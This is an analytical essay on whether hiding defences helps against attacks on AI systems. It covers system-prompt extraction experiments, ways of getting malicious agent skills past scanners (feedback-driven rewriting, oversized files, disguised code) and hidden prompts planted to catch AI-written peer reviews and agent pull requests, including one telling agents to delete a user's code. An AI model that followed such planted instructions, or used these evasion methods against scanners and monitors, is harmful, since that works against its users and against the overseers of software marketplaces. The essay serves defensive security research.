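*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long defences last. It concludes that short tests are misleading and that companies need sustained security testing. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells such testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tool.

A chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Google's safety filters off, had three secrets in its system prompt. A second system built on the same model tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies. It knew nothing about the defences in advance. In one simple case, it inferred a hidden rule by noticing that the chatbot refused requests containing a certain phrase but answered those with a near-synonym, so it kept to the synonym.

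After 25 rounds, the chatbot with no defence had revealed its whole prompt, but none of the defended ones had. The team then continued the attack for up to 500 rounds, stopping early if a single reply revealed all three secrets.

| Defence | Rounds until all three secrets leaked | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages (fixed patterns and an AI judge) | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 | 490 |
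| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |

The attacker got almost nothing for a long time and then everything in a single round, so an owner watching for the leaks to grow steadily would have had little warning.

Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attempts against a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, whether it was used alone or with the other defences. They present it as the one defence that held, but they searched for leaks by looking for exact text, much as the filter did. A reply that spelled a secret out letter by letter could have passed the filter and gone uncounted, a limitation they acknowledge. Their claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is also too strong. When they combined the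 other defences without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but the replies scored too low to have contained a secret.

#### Stronger models on both sides

Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones resist much longer. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from Google DeepMind, used 16 agents that share notes and the best attacks found so far. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 attempts to make a model take an action that its user hadn't asked for. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon as the defender resisted in 87% of scenarios through the first 150 attempts, and in 66% through all 320. Gemini 3.6 Flash and three leading models with downloadable weights resisted in only 1%. (Google DeepMind had turned off the extra protections it normally puts around Gemini.)

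The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. None of the three older Gemini models that Kurakin and colleagues tried as attackers beat Gemini 4 Argon even once in 150 attempts. Attackers may therefore be able to uncover a secret this year that they could not have uncovered last year, even if the owner has changed nothing.

Sharing successful strategies between scenarios also helped the attacker, as Swire's model of disclosure predicts. When the attacker had to start each scenario from scratch, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted through 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could carry successful strategies over to the next scenario, that fell to 5%.

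### Informed and uninformed attackers

Few studies compare attackers who face the same defence and differ only in what they know. One of them tested MELON, the defence that runs an agent twice.

Kurakin and colleagues varied whether the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could see the defending model's reasoning. Reasoning can reveal why an attack failed, and an owner can easily hide it, although it is not quite an implementation detail.

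*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) studied SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in outside text. Two attackers each had the finished model and searched for a string of characters that would make it obey such an instruction. One attacker also had copies that the developer had saved during training. It found a string that worked on an early, weaker copy, then adjusted it for each later one. The table gives the results for a Llama 3 model, with each attacker reusing one string on 198 new prompts.

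| What the owner could hide | Attack success when hidden | Attack success when known |
|---|---|---|
| MELON's design and code | 76% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash's reasoning | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash's reasoning | 30% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning | 0% | 8% |
| Copies saved during SecAlign's training | 0% | 75% |

The two-point differences could easily be chance, since each comes from 100 scenarios. Hiding Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning gave a larger benefit of 12 points, but using Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker raised the success rate by 39 points with the reasoning still hidden.

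SecAlign is the exception. Without the copies, the less informed attacker failed even with as many search steps as the better informed one. But keeping the copies secret would have protected the model less than the table suggests. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues found that an attacker could imitate them by blending the original model with the defended one, if both are public. In a smaller test, with a separate string for each of 20 prompts, this worked 90% of the time.

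Two other studies come close to a fair comparison. One, *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), tested whether it helps an attacker to know the names of the user and the model, which are details of a deployment rather than of a defence. Knowing the names increased attack success by 4.1%, while guessing them wrong slightly reduced it.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for medical AI systems. Attacks aimed at particular steps of the defence succeeded in 3–14% of cases, while an attacker who rewrote the text up to five times after seeing the system's answers succeeded in 27–35%. These results can't show whether feedback helps an attacker more than knowing the design, because the second attacker used different attacks, which were also stronger when there was no defence. A proper test would give the same attacker the design, the feedback,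 both or neither.

### The risk of getting caught

In all these experiments the attacker could fail hundreds of times without consequences. Supporters of secrecy can fairly object that, in practice, probing may give the attacker away.

Suppose that an attacker needs n probes to reconstruct a rule, and that the owner notices each one with probability d. The attacker finishes unnoticed with probability

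(1 − d)ⁿ.

If learning the rule takes 100 probes and the owner has an independent 2% chance of noticing each one, the attacker's chance of learning it unnoticed is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The owner would therefore catch the attacker about seven times out of eight.

| Probes needed | Owner notices 0.1% of probes | Owner notices 2% of probes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | 87% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% |
| 390 | 68% | 0.04% |

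Seven probes can be enough to find a scanner's threshold, so even a fairly watchful owner can't expect to keep it secret. The last row uses the number of attempts needed in the quickest of Deep and colleagues' successful long attacks. That attack would almost certainly have failed against an owner who noticed 2% of attempts and acted on them.

It is a large assumption that the owner will act on probes, because they have to recognise a probe among ordinary mistakes and then do something that stops the attacker, such as changing the rule. If the owner only closes the account, the attacker can open another and keep what they have learned. If the owner catches 2% of probes, a campaign of 100 probes is caught twice on average and so uses about three accounts. Closing an account at once also lets the attacker see which probe was noticed, so the owner may do better to leave the account open and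 change the rule later.

An attacker who has a private copy of the detector can run all 100 probes on their own computer, where d is zero, and finish unnoticed every time. An owner who sells the detector as a product has to assume that some customers will do this.

Attackers may be able to develop an attack on a close relative of the defended model instead of an exact copy. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues developed an attack string on one Llama model with SecAlign. Without changes, the string worked 64% of the time on a newer Llama model with an improved version of the same defence. Strings developed on models from other families, Mistral and Qwen, never worked. A company that builds its defence on a popular public model therefore lets attackers practise on a related model, even if it never releases the defence. With the open-source skill scanners that Ji and colleagues surveyed, anyone can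 practise on an exact copy.

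## What attackers gain from reading a skill scanner's rules

An attacker with a copy of an open-source skill scanner can read its rules and test skills against it. Keeping the rules private stops attackers from reading them, but those who can submit skills can still learn from the verdicts. Published tests usually involve an attacker who knows either nothing or everything about the scanner, so estimating the value of hiding the rules requires combining results from several studies.

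### SkillGate and attackers who haven't read its rules

Yang and colleagues tested the SkillGate scanner on 1,650 skill files, of which 150 were malicious. The harmless files came from public repositories, and the malicious ones were handmade examples of eight kinds of attack. SkillGate's 530 patterns matched 135 of the malicious files and 406 of the harmless ones. Its language-model judge then cleared almost all of the harmless files, but also about 20 malicious ones. SkillGate's final recall was 0.769, with a false-positive rate of 1.13%.

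SkillGate therefore missed about 35 malicious files. The judge misclassified 20 of them, and the other 15 never reached it because they matched no pattern. An attacker who has read the patterns can try to write a skill that matches none of them. If that works, the judge's accuracy doesn't matter, because the skill never reaches it. Yang and colleagues left this kind of attacker out of their test.

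The patterns save money, but an owner can have the judge read every file instead. When Yang and colleagues tested this, recall was 0.804, the false-positive rate was 1.76%, and the judge read about 1,400 more tokens per file. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, estimated that a language model could read all 134,934 skills they collected from three marketplaces in full for about $76. They used a different model, but at such prices a company would do better to pay for the extra reading than to rely on keeping the patterns secret. The judge might still do worse against skills written to fool it, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

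### Attackers who have read everything

Ji and colleagues gave their attacker the scanners' complete rules. They took 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of the ClawHub marketplace, all matching published lists of known threats, and wrote a program to disguise them without removing the harmful part. They ran six scanners on the whole collection and two slower ones, which consult a language model, on a random sample of 100 skills.

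The program can change how a skill looks, or it can exploit a scanner's blind spots. Exploiting blind spots got at least 90% of the skills past each scanner. Changing the appearance got more than 80% past most of the rule-based scanners, although one of them let through only 68%. Changing the appearance worked least well against Nova, which compares the meaning of a text with known attacks, and this is harder to evade than a search for exact phrases. The number of problems Nova reported fell by 46%, compared with 81% to 98% for the other seven scanners.

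Ji and colleagues also tried the program on 622 malicious skills from a second collection of real cases. Cisco's scanner, using only its fixed rules, caught 99% of the originals and 10% of the skills whose appearance had changed.

Ji and colleagues had no comparison group of attackers who faced the same scanners without knowing the rules, so we can't tell how much of that 89-point fall secrecy would have prevented. Besides reading the rules, their program scanned each skill again after every change and kept the change only if the scanner reported fewer problems. An attacker who had never seen the rules could also have used this trial and error.

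### Reading rules and seeing verdicts

Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, tested an attacker who used only feedback from two rule-based scanners. The test began with 20 malicious skills that both scanners caught. In each round, a program wrote four new versions of each skill, the scanners scored them, and the program kept the version that looked least suspicious. One scanner caught none of the 20 after the first round, and the other caught none after the second, by which point the program had written eight versions of each skill.

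At the other extreme, the attack in *PhantomSkill* (Lin and Yu, 2026) uses neither a scanner's rules nor its verdicts. It disguises malicious code as an ordinary programming mistake. Ji and colleagues tried it on their eight scanners, and it did not reduce the number of reported problems on any of them. On a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, Cisco's scanner caught more of the disguised versions than of the originals.

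| Attack | Used the rules? | Used verdicts? | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Yu's disguise, against Cisco's scanner | No | No | 64% | 85% |
| Lan and Xiao's rewriting, against two other scanners | No | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Ji and colleagues' rewriting, against Cisco's scanner | Yes | Yes | 64% | 5% |

These attacks differ in more than what the attacker knew, so comparing two rows doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge. No row covers an attacker who reads the rules but never sees a verdict. Still, the middle row shows that feedback alone can be enough to evade a scanner, at least one that looks for fixed patterns. Against such scanners, reading the rules may mainly save the attacker some attempts.

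The top row also depends on what counts as catching a skill. In Lin and Yu's own tests, Cisco's fixed rules labelled only 17% of the disguised scripts as malware, compared with 24% of the undisguised ones. But they flagged every disguised script as a security weakness, so an owner who blocked skills for either reason would have stopped them all.

An attacker may not need feedback from the scanner they want to beat. In *PyCache Trap*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) exploited a difference between the code that scanners read and the code that runs. They tried up to five versions of each skill, adjusting the wording in response to each scanner's findings. Between 94% and 100% of their 100 skills got past each of seven scanners.

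They then took skills adapted to one scanner and submitted them unchanged to the others. Three scanners built on Anthropic's Claude accepted every one. Cisco's accepted at least 94%, while a scanner called HSS accepted between 10% and 62%, depending on which scanner the skills had been adapted to. A company therefore gains little from keeping its rules secret if its scanner misses the same attacks as a public one that attackers can practise on.

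### A mixture of attackers

Most real attackers probably fall between the two assumptions, with some who study the scanner and others who don't bother. Let p be the share of malicious skills whose authors know how to get past a scanner. If the scanner catches a proportion r₁ of those skills and r₀ of the rest, its overall recall is

(1 − p)·r₀ + p·r₁.

Suppose that r₀ is 0.77, as for SkillGate, and r₁ is 0.10, as for Cisco's scanner after Ji and colleagues' program had changed the skills' appearance. If p is 30%, recall falls from 0.77 to

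0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.57.

This mixes figures from two systems and two sets of skills, so it is only an illustration.

Hiding the rules might restore only some of the missing 20 points. If two thirds of the informed attackers could learn the same things from the scanner's verdicts, secrecy would lower p only to 20% and raise recall by 7 points, to about 0.64.

The share p also counts skills, not people, and a few people can upload many skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, and two accounts had published 81% of them. If the owners of those two accounts had been the only ones who knew how to get past the scanner, recall would have been about 0.23.

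Comparing the recall of public scanners in one study with that of private scanners in another is not a sound way to estimate the value of secrecy, as the results for Cisco's scanner show. Its rules are public in all five of these tests, and nobody had disguised the skills specifically to evade it.

| Test | Malicious skills | Caught by Cisco's scanner | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
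| Ji and colleagues | 622 real cases | 99% | Not measured on a matching set |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 80 | 91% | 33 of 60 |
| Yang and colleagues | 150 handmade | 47% | 261 of 1,500 |
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944, mostly computer-generated | 36% | 384 of 4,000 |
| Etteib and colleagues | 65 real cases | 15% | 0 of 13 |

Some of the variation comes from settings, such as how serious a finding must be to count, and some comes from the choice of skills. Etteib and colleagues sampled skills that their own detector or a comparison method had flagged, which puts scanners with different strengths at a disadvantage. Tests of one scanner differed by 84 points, a larger difference than hiding its rules could plausibly make.

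### Private rules on top of public ones

An owner can publish most of a scanner's rules and keep a smaller set private. The public rules let outsiders find mistakes, and the private ones can catch some of the skills written by attackers who have studied the public rules. Suppose, in the example above, that the private rules catch half of the skills that informed attackers get past the public rules. The scanner would then catch 55% of the informed attackers' skills instead of 10%, and overall recall would rise from 0.57 to at least 0.70. The improvement would last until attackers worked out the private rules.

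ClawHub comes close to this arrangement. Its scanner, ClawScan, combines several other scanners with an AI judge, and ClawHub publishes the configuration it runs in production. ClawHub says it does this because the field is new and moving fast, and because researchers can use the configuration to reproduce its results, test improvements and help it detect more. It also offers them a dataset that it refreshes every week. OpenClaw, which runs ClawHub, also has VirusTotal scan every published skill. VirusTotal is a Google service that checks files with many companies' antivirus engines, and most of those companies keep their detection signatures private.

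Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, so an attacker can test an attack there without knowing the signatures. But VirusTotal shares uploaded files with security companies, so testing there may reveal the attack. An attacker can run an open-source scanner on their own machine without alerting its owner.

A private layer adds little if it has the same limits as the public one. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub that nothing had blocked. The attacker behind one of them had made it too large for the scanners' size limits and got it past both ClawScan and VirusTotal. The attacker may have looked up the limits or just guessed that scanners have them. Either way, a real attacker adapted to an implementation detail, and Yang and colleagues left out attackers of this kind.

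Private rules are not necessarily good rules, either. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. VirusTotal flagged only four harmless skills but caught just 22% of the malicious ones. The full version of Sentry's scanner, which uses a language model, caught 98% but flagged 937 harmless skills. VirusTotal's recall was 66 points higher on the 703 real cases alone, as one would expect of signatures written for known malware. Such signatures work well while attackers reuse the same malware, but most of the benchmark consists of new examples. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) also found that a scanner can have few false positives and still miss most malicious skills. It warns that its results do not measure resistance to evasion, and neither do Guo and colleagues' results.

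Other companies publish a general outline of what they check, which leaves room to keep the details private. Snyk's *Skill Inspector* lists the kinds of risk it looks for, such as access to bank accounts or downloads from unverifiable sources, and rates how serious each one is. Honest developers can learn what to avoid from a list like this without seeing every test. The marketplace skills.sh uses Snyk and two other outside services to scan its skills, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation describes strict, balanced and permissive policies, and a company can also write its own, which it could keep private even though Cisco's rules are public.

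A vendor may also keep its rules private for commercial reasons, so its secrecy is weak evidence that hiding rules stops attacks. ClawHub faces real attackers every day and still considers outside help worth the exposure, so its decision is more informative.

### Revealing less in the verdict

If attackers can learn almost as much from verdicts as from rules, an owner who hides the rules also has to consider what the verdicts reveal. A ClawHub (2026) page for one skill shows the scanner's verdict, its confidence, the name of the AI model that gave it and a summary of the reasons. These details help users decide what to install, but they also help an attacker revise a skill that got a bad review.

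A marketplace could publish only "accepted" or "rejected" instead of a score. Lan and Xiao's program used scores to choose the least suspicious of four versions, so if it had seen only rejections, it would not have known which version was closest to passing. The marketplace could also limit submissions. But if each account could submit one skill a day, an attacker with four accounts could still test two rounds of four versions in two days. Such limits are more useful when opening an account costs money, or when a rejected skill leads staff to check the account's other uploads.

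AI judges also don't always give the same verdict on the same file. Yang and colleagues ran SkillGate three times on the same files. It flagged 26 harmless files at least once, but only about seven of them every time. If its verdicts on malicious files vary as much, an attacker could get a malicious skill accepted by resubmitting it unchanged. The owner can prevent this by recording the first verdict on each file and reusing it whenever the same file is submitted.

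Removing the explanations from ClawHub's web pages would inconvenience its users more than its attackers, who can rehearse with the published configuration.

### Judging a skill by its effects

The remaining option is to depend less on details that attackers can avoid. A skill that steals passwords can describe itself in countless ways, but it has to read a password and send it somewhere. Ji and colleagues' auditor checks for effects like these by running the skill in a sealed-off environment with marked data. It reports a problem if that data is sent to an address that isn't on a trusted list, or if the skill writes files where it shouldn't.

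On the benchmark of 150 malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguised ones, the auditor caught 97%. Its false-positive rate was 2%, or three false alarms in 150 tests of 50 harmless skills, which is a small sample for judging a whole marketplace. On the 622 real cases, it caught 87% on average, and the disguises made little difference. It also caught 89% of the benchmark skills that used Lin and Yu's disguise, although Ji and colleagues had not designed it to resist that disguise.

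Nobody in the study adapted an attack to the auditor. Ji and colleagues built their disguises to fool scanners that read files, and Lin and Yu's attack predates the auditor. A fair test would let an attacker read the auditor's design, submit skills and revise them after each result, as attackers could with the rule-based scanners. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a skill might detect that it is being tested and run harmlessly, and they expect defenders to reduce this problem without solving it. In most of the real cases the auditor missed, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. An attacker might be able to produce that outcome deliberately.

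The auditor can also miss attacks if its designers overlook something. When Ji and colleagues switched off the part that follows instructions a skill creates while running, detection of one disguised form fell from 95% to 30%. An owner might want to hide some of the auditor's details, including its lists of sensitive files and trusted addresses. Hiding them could well make it stronger, but again there is no measurement of the effect.

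Lan and Xiao's results have the same limitation. Their auditor, which also runs skills and watches what happens, still caught at least 19 of the 20 skills after every round of rewriting. But the rewriting program chose each version by how well it evaded the two rule-based scanners, and never received the auditor's verdicts.

Liao and colleagues did let their attacker adapt to the defence. Their tool rebuilds a skill's program from the code that a reader can see and compares the result with what would actually run. It caught all 100 skills that the attacker revised in response to it, but the attacker could change only the wording, which doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison is close to a true barrier against skills that run something other than their visible code. It doesn't detect other kinds of attack, so the tool uses less certain methods for those. Across five kinds of attack,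 it caught 93% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones.

Watching what a skill does when it runs can also reduce false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* compared Cisco's scanner, with its language model switched on, with a system that combines fixed rules, an AI judge and evidence from running the skill. Both caught 68 of 80 malicious skills, but Cisco's scanner flagged 40 of 60 harmless ones and the combined system flagged five. To separate harmful skills from ordinary ones, *SkillSentry* (2026) runs the same task with and without the skill and attributes to the skill only the effects that appear when it is present.

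All this takes longer than reading a file. Ji and colleagues' auditor needed about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. A person waiting to install a skill might find that annoying, but a marketplace has to audit each version only once. Guo and colleagues cite a report that daily submissions on major marketplaces had passed 500. At 153 seconds each, a single machine could audit 500 skills in about 21 hours.

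## Whether planted instructions still catch AI agents once the method is known

Some defenders plant instructions for other people's AI agents to read. An agent that obeys them reveals itself or stops working. Several of these traps still caught people in 2026 after their methods had become public, even though anyone who knows the trick can look for the planted text and remove it.

### Two phrases in every paper

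The largest trial took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review each other's papers before the organisers decide which to accept. At least one author of every paper has to serve as a reviewer, according to Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026). The organisers describe the trial in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Each reviewer worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

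The organisers then compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction for language models in the paper's PDF, telling them to include both phrases in their review. A person reading the page would not see it. In experiments shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

Ignoring order, the number of possible pairs is

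(170,000 × 169,999) / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion.

An honest reviewer who happens to use two phrases from the dictionary has about a 1 in 14 billion chance of using the pair for that paper.

ICML's organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They checked each review by hand, in case the reviewer had only been reporting the hidden instruction, and then deleted the reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were the designated reviewers for submitted papers, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of submissions. The organisers also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the detector had flagged more than half of their reviews.

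### Why the phrases were random

The organisers based their method on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which aimed in part to avoid accusing honest reviewers. A detector that looks for AI-sounding prose will repeatedly accuse an innocent person who happens to write that way. If the organisers choose the phrase at random, independently of what the reviewer writes, they can cap the risk of a false accusation whatever the reviewer's style.

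Let W be the number of phrases they might have drawn, and let M be the number of matches between those phrases and all the honest reviews. A review that contains three of the phrases adds three to M. The chance of falsely flagging even one review is then at most

M / W.

Rao and colleagues checked this on 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed. The reviews contained an average of 4.6 terms each from a list of 1,000 rare technical terms. That makes about 46,000 matches (M) for 1,000 possible terms (W), so the organisers should expect to accuse about 46 innocent reviewers (M/W). Because M/W is far above 1, it is also no use as a limit on the probability of a false accusation. Invented citations, made of a random surname and a year, did much better. They had only about 320 matches for 109,989 possibilities, which puts the risk of accusing any innocent reviewer at 0.3%.

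Organisers with a small list can reduce the risk by ignoring some reviews or some phrases, but they then miss some guilty reviewers. The table shows how three kinds of planted text performed when the instruction was in white type on a white page. For the last column, Rao and colleagues mixed 100 AI-written reviews into the 2021 set and kept the risk of any false flag below 1%.

| Planted text | Possible values | Models included it | Survived rewording by another model | AI reviews caught |
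|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% | 100% |
| Set opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% | 6% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% | 0% |

ICML used pairs of phrases, which gave it a far larger W than any of these. Agarwal and colleagues put the risk of even one false flag across all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. They don't show their working, but round numbers can reproduce the result. If there were 40,000 such reviews and each contained nine phrases from the dictionary by chance, each would contain 36 pairs, and M/W would be 40,000 × 36 / 14.4 billion, or 0.0001.

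The random pair looks like a key, but it doesn't stop anyone from cheating, because every reviewer receives it inside the PDF. Rao, Kumar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, describe the phrase as known to the editors and not to the reviewers, but a reviewer who inspects the file can find it. Choosing the pair at random protects honest reviewers from being flagged by chance, but catching cheaters still depends on their not inspecting the file.

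### Who still falls for a public trick

People had many chances to learn about planted instructions. Rao and colleagues published their method and code in 2025. That November, *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reported that some authors were hiding prompts in their own papers to counter AI-written reviews. Agarwal and colleagues say that ICML's use of the method was also public for almost the entire review period, and that the method was not difficult to get around.

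The most likely explanation is that reviewers who paste in a chatbot's review unread also don't follow news about reviewing or check files for hidden text, since they are using AI to save time. A reviewer who reads the chatbot's draft carefully may well delete a phrase that seems out of place, and so avoid detection without knowing the phrase was planted. The method therefore detects carelessness more than AI use. Agarwal and colleagues similarly write that it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses".

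A reviewer who suspected hidden instructions could not always rely on a chatbot to find them, at least in 2025. Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether papers contained hidden text that would affect a review. It detected the planted citation instruction 19% of the time and the other two kinds less often. Sometimes it detected the instruction but still followed it when asked for a review. Removing the last page, where the instruction usually sat, worked better. When Rao and colleagues moved the instruction to the middle of the paper to counter this, the model followed it only 46% of the time in one test and 21% in another. Newer models may be better at detecting planted text, and anyone who copies the whole PDF into a plain text editor has a good chance of seeing it.

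Nobody can count the people who got away. Let N be the number of AI-written reviews under Policy A, e the share whose authors removed or avoided the phrases, and f the chance that a model follows the instruction. The number caught is

N × (1 − e) × f.

If f is 0.8, then 795 catches imply about 1,000 reviews by people who took no precautions. If half of the cheats took precautions, there were about 2,000 AI-written reviews, and if nine in ten did, there were about 10,000. The published results fit all of these totals equally well. One hint that the detector missed a fair number is that 455 of the 506 reviewers it flagged had the phrases in no more than half of their reviews. They may have written the other reviews themselves or edited them more carefully.

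The results also can't show how many more people ICML would have caught if the method had stayed secret. That would require comparing reviews from before and after the news got out, and there was hardly any time before it did. Publicity may even have helped the organisers, since some reviewers who heard about the trap may have decided to write their own reviews. This would have reduced the number of people caught while improving the reviews.

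### Objections at NeurIPS

Another large machine learning conference, NeurIPS, planted prompts in the papers for its December 2026 meeting. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, which breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. Nihar Shah, who worked on the method with Rao and ran the ICML effort, shared it with the NeurIPS team, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

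NeurIPS seems not to have varied its prompt between papers, a step that protects honest reviewers. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. The phrases it asked for included "The claims of the paper", which plenty of people might write unprompted. If one honest review in a thousand contained all the phrases by chance, there would be 40 false accusations among 40,000 honest reviews, and no calculation like ICML's could rule them out. NeurIPS may have had other checks or other sets of phrases. A fixed prompt is also easier to defeat, because one person can warn every reviewer by posting the phrases online.

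The organising committee told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss the prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention". That is a reasonable argument for not publishing the phrases if they were the same everywhere, but a poor one for keeping the whole scheme quiet, because ICML had already caught hundreds of people with a publicly described method.

The silence also did some damage. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word documents for reviewing, which makes some hidden prompts visible. When he found one in a paper, he assumed its authors had planted it, as some do to win a favourable AI review, and rejected the paper. He reversed the decision after finding a prompt in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss the matter on Reddit. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same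 reason. The committee has been telling reviewers who ask about the prompts not to penalise the authors, but this doesn't reach those who don't ask. A general announcement at the start would have prevented the misunderstanding without revealing the phrases.

Auer's main objection would remain even then. He wrote that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that peer review depends on. Atito called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review. Shah replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" at ICML because they were tired of reviewers who copied and pasted without effort. ICML could also point out that its reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use AI, so the trap tested whether they kept that promise. Auer's objection has more force where people have made no such promise, as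 is usual in open-source software.

### Traps in open-source projects

Volunteers who maintain open-source software receive pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to read and accept or reject. AI agents have made these very easy to produce. The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools that AI agents can connect to, used to get a handful a day, but by early 2026 was getting 20 to 50 or more.

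Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* describes how a project maintainer used prompt injection to identify pull requests from AI agents. The maintainer added a visible note to CONTRIBUTING.md, the file that tells people how to contribute, offering automated agents faster approval if they put three robot emojis in the title of their pull request. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis. The maintainer guessed that eight of the other 19 also came from agents, which would mean that the note caught about 72% of the agents' pull requests.

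The whole note was visible, but its offer was misleading because the maintainer used the emojis to put human contributors first. A careful human reader might have suspected this, but the agents' owners apparently either hadn't read the note or had left the agents to deal with it. The figures cover one day, before the maintainer published the story, so they can't show whether the note kept working once people knew its purpose.

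The trap at Ghostty, a terminal program created by Mitchell Hashimoto, is less polite. Ghostty's *AI Policy* openly sets rules for outside contributors who use AI and describes most of them as "just not good enough". The project's AGENTS.md tells agents never to open a pull request. If the user asks for one, the agent is told to add a file containing the sentence "I'm a sad, dumb little AI driver with no real skills." Contributors who check their changes before submitting will see the sentence and delete it. The project instantly bans anyone who leaves it in. Hashimoto has said that this "catches folks all the time", according to YouTube Summaries' *Prompt Injection as a Filter for Lazy AI PR-Slingers* (2026), a written summary of a programmer's video.

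Anyone can read AGENTS.md, and other projects were discussing the trick openly by June. In *Tightening AI submission policy* (Fischer, 2026), a mailing-list exchange among developers of the mapping program QGIS, one contributor recommends copying it. The trap has also unintentionally caught a contributor to Docusaurus, an unrelated project. Their pull request included the planted sentence, apparently because their agent had loaded Ghostty's file.

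#### Whose agent is it?

Some developers dislike these traps even when there is no deception. Sjors (2025), in *doc*, proposed an AGENTS.md for the main Bitcoin software that would ask agents to name themselves in the description of each change. It was a plain request in a public file, and Sjors acknowledged that anyone could delete the resulting line. One developer thought it would catch very few people who wanted to hide their use of AI, since they would have to be "asleep at the wheel" to miss it. (The maintainers of Ghostty seem to have found quite a few such people.)

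Another commenter called the change "subversive to a developer's tools". Sjors took this objection further, arguing that an anonymous developer who uses a language model to disguise their writing style might forget to remove the line. An adversary could then subpoena the AI company's records and perhaps identify the developer. The project already had a bot that closed many low-quality submissions. After four days, a maintainer closed the proposal as too controversial for such a small change.

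The developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, had a similar argument in February 2026. Matteo Golin proposed adding instructions to the contribution guide and the pull request forms, some of them "somewhere inconspicuous". Ideally, these would make an agent write something that a maintainer would notice but its user wouldn't. Jean (2026) replied that shipping prompt injections with the software was "a fundamental breach of user trust", and asked why the project shouldn't go on to delete Claude Code from users' computers.

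Jean meant this as an absurd comparison, but the developer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, later did something similar. He added an instruction telling AI agents to delete their jqwik tests and code, and then received threats, according to Gizmodo's *Dev Says He’s Getting Threats After Leaving a Booby Trap*. An agent that obeys such an instruction destroys its user's work, while Ghostty's trap only embarrasses the user. But both depend on the agent obeying someone other than its user, and a user can't easily tell in advance which kind of instruction a project has planted.

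Keeping a phrase secret would also have been awkward for NuttX. Golin asked for "clever injections" on a public mailing list, so any phrase suggested there would have been public.

### Decoys for attacking agents

A criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a company has more reason to study the defence than careless reviewers and contributors, who lose little by ignoring the possibility of a trap. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tests planted text against such agents. Tracebit sells decoys, such as fake passwords, that raise an alarm when an intruder reads them. Its new idea was to add a short text to the decoy that would also stop an AI intruder. The text mentions a subject that the model or its provider treats as forbidden, so either the model refuses to continue or the provider cuts it off.

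Tracebit built an imitation company account on Amazon's cloud service, with about 300 resources and ten attack routes. Agents running on five models started with limited access and were told to do as much as they could without destroying anything. Tracebit ran 152 tests, some with the plain account and the rest with one decoy secret added that contained the text.

| Result | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
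|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
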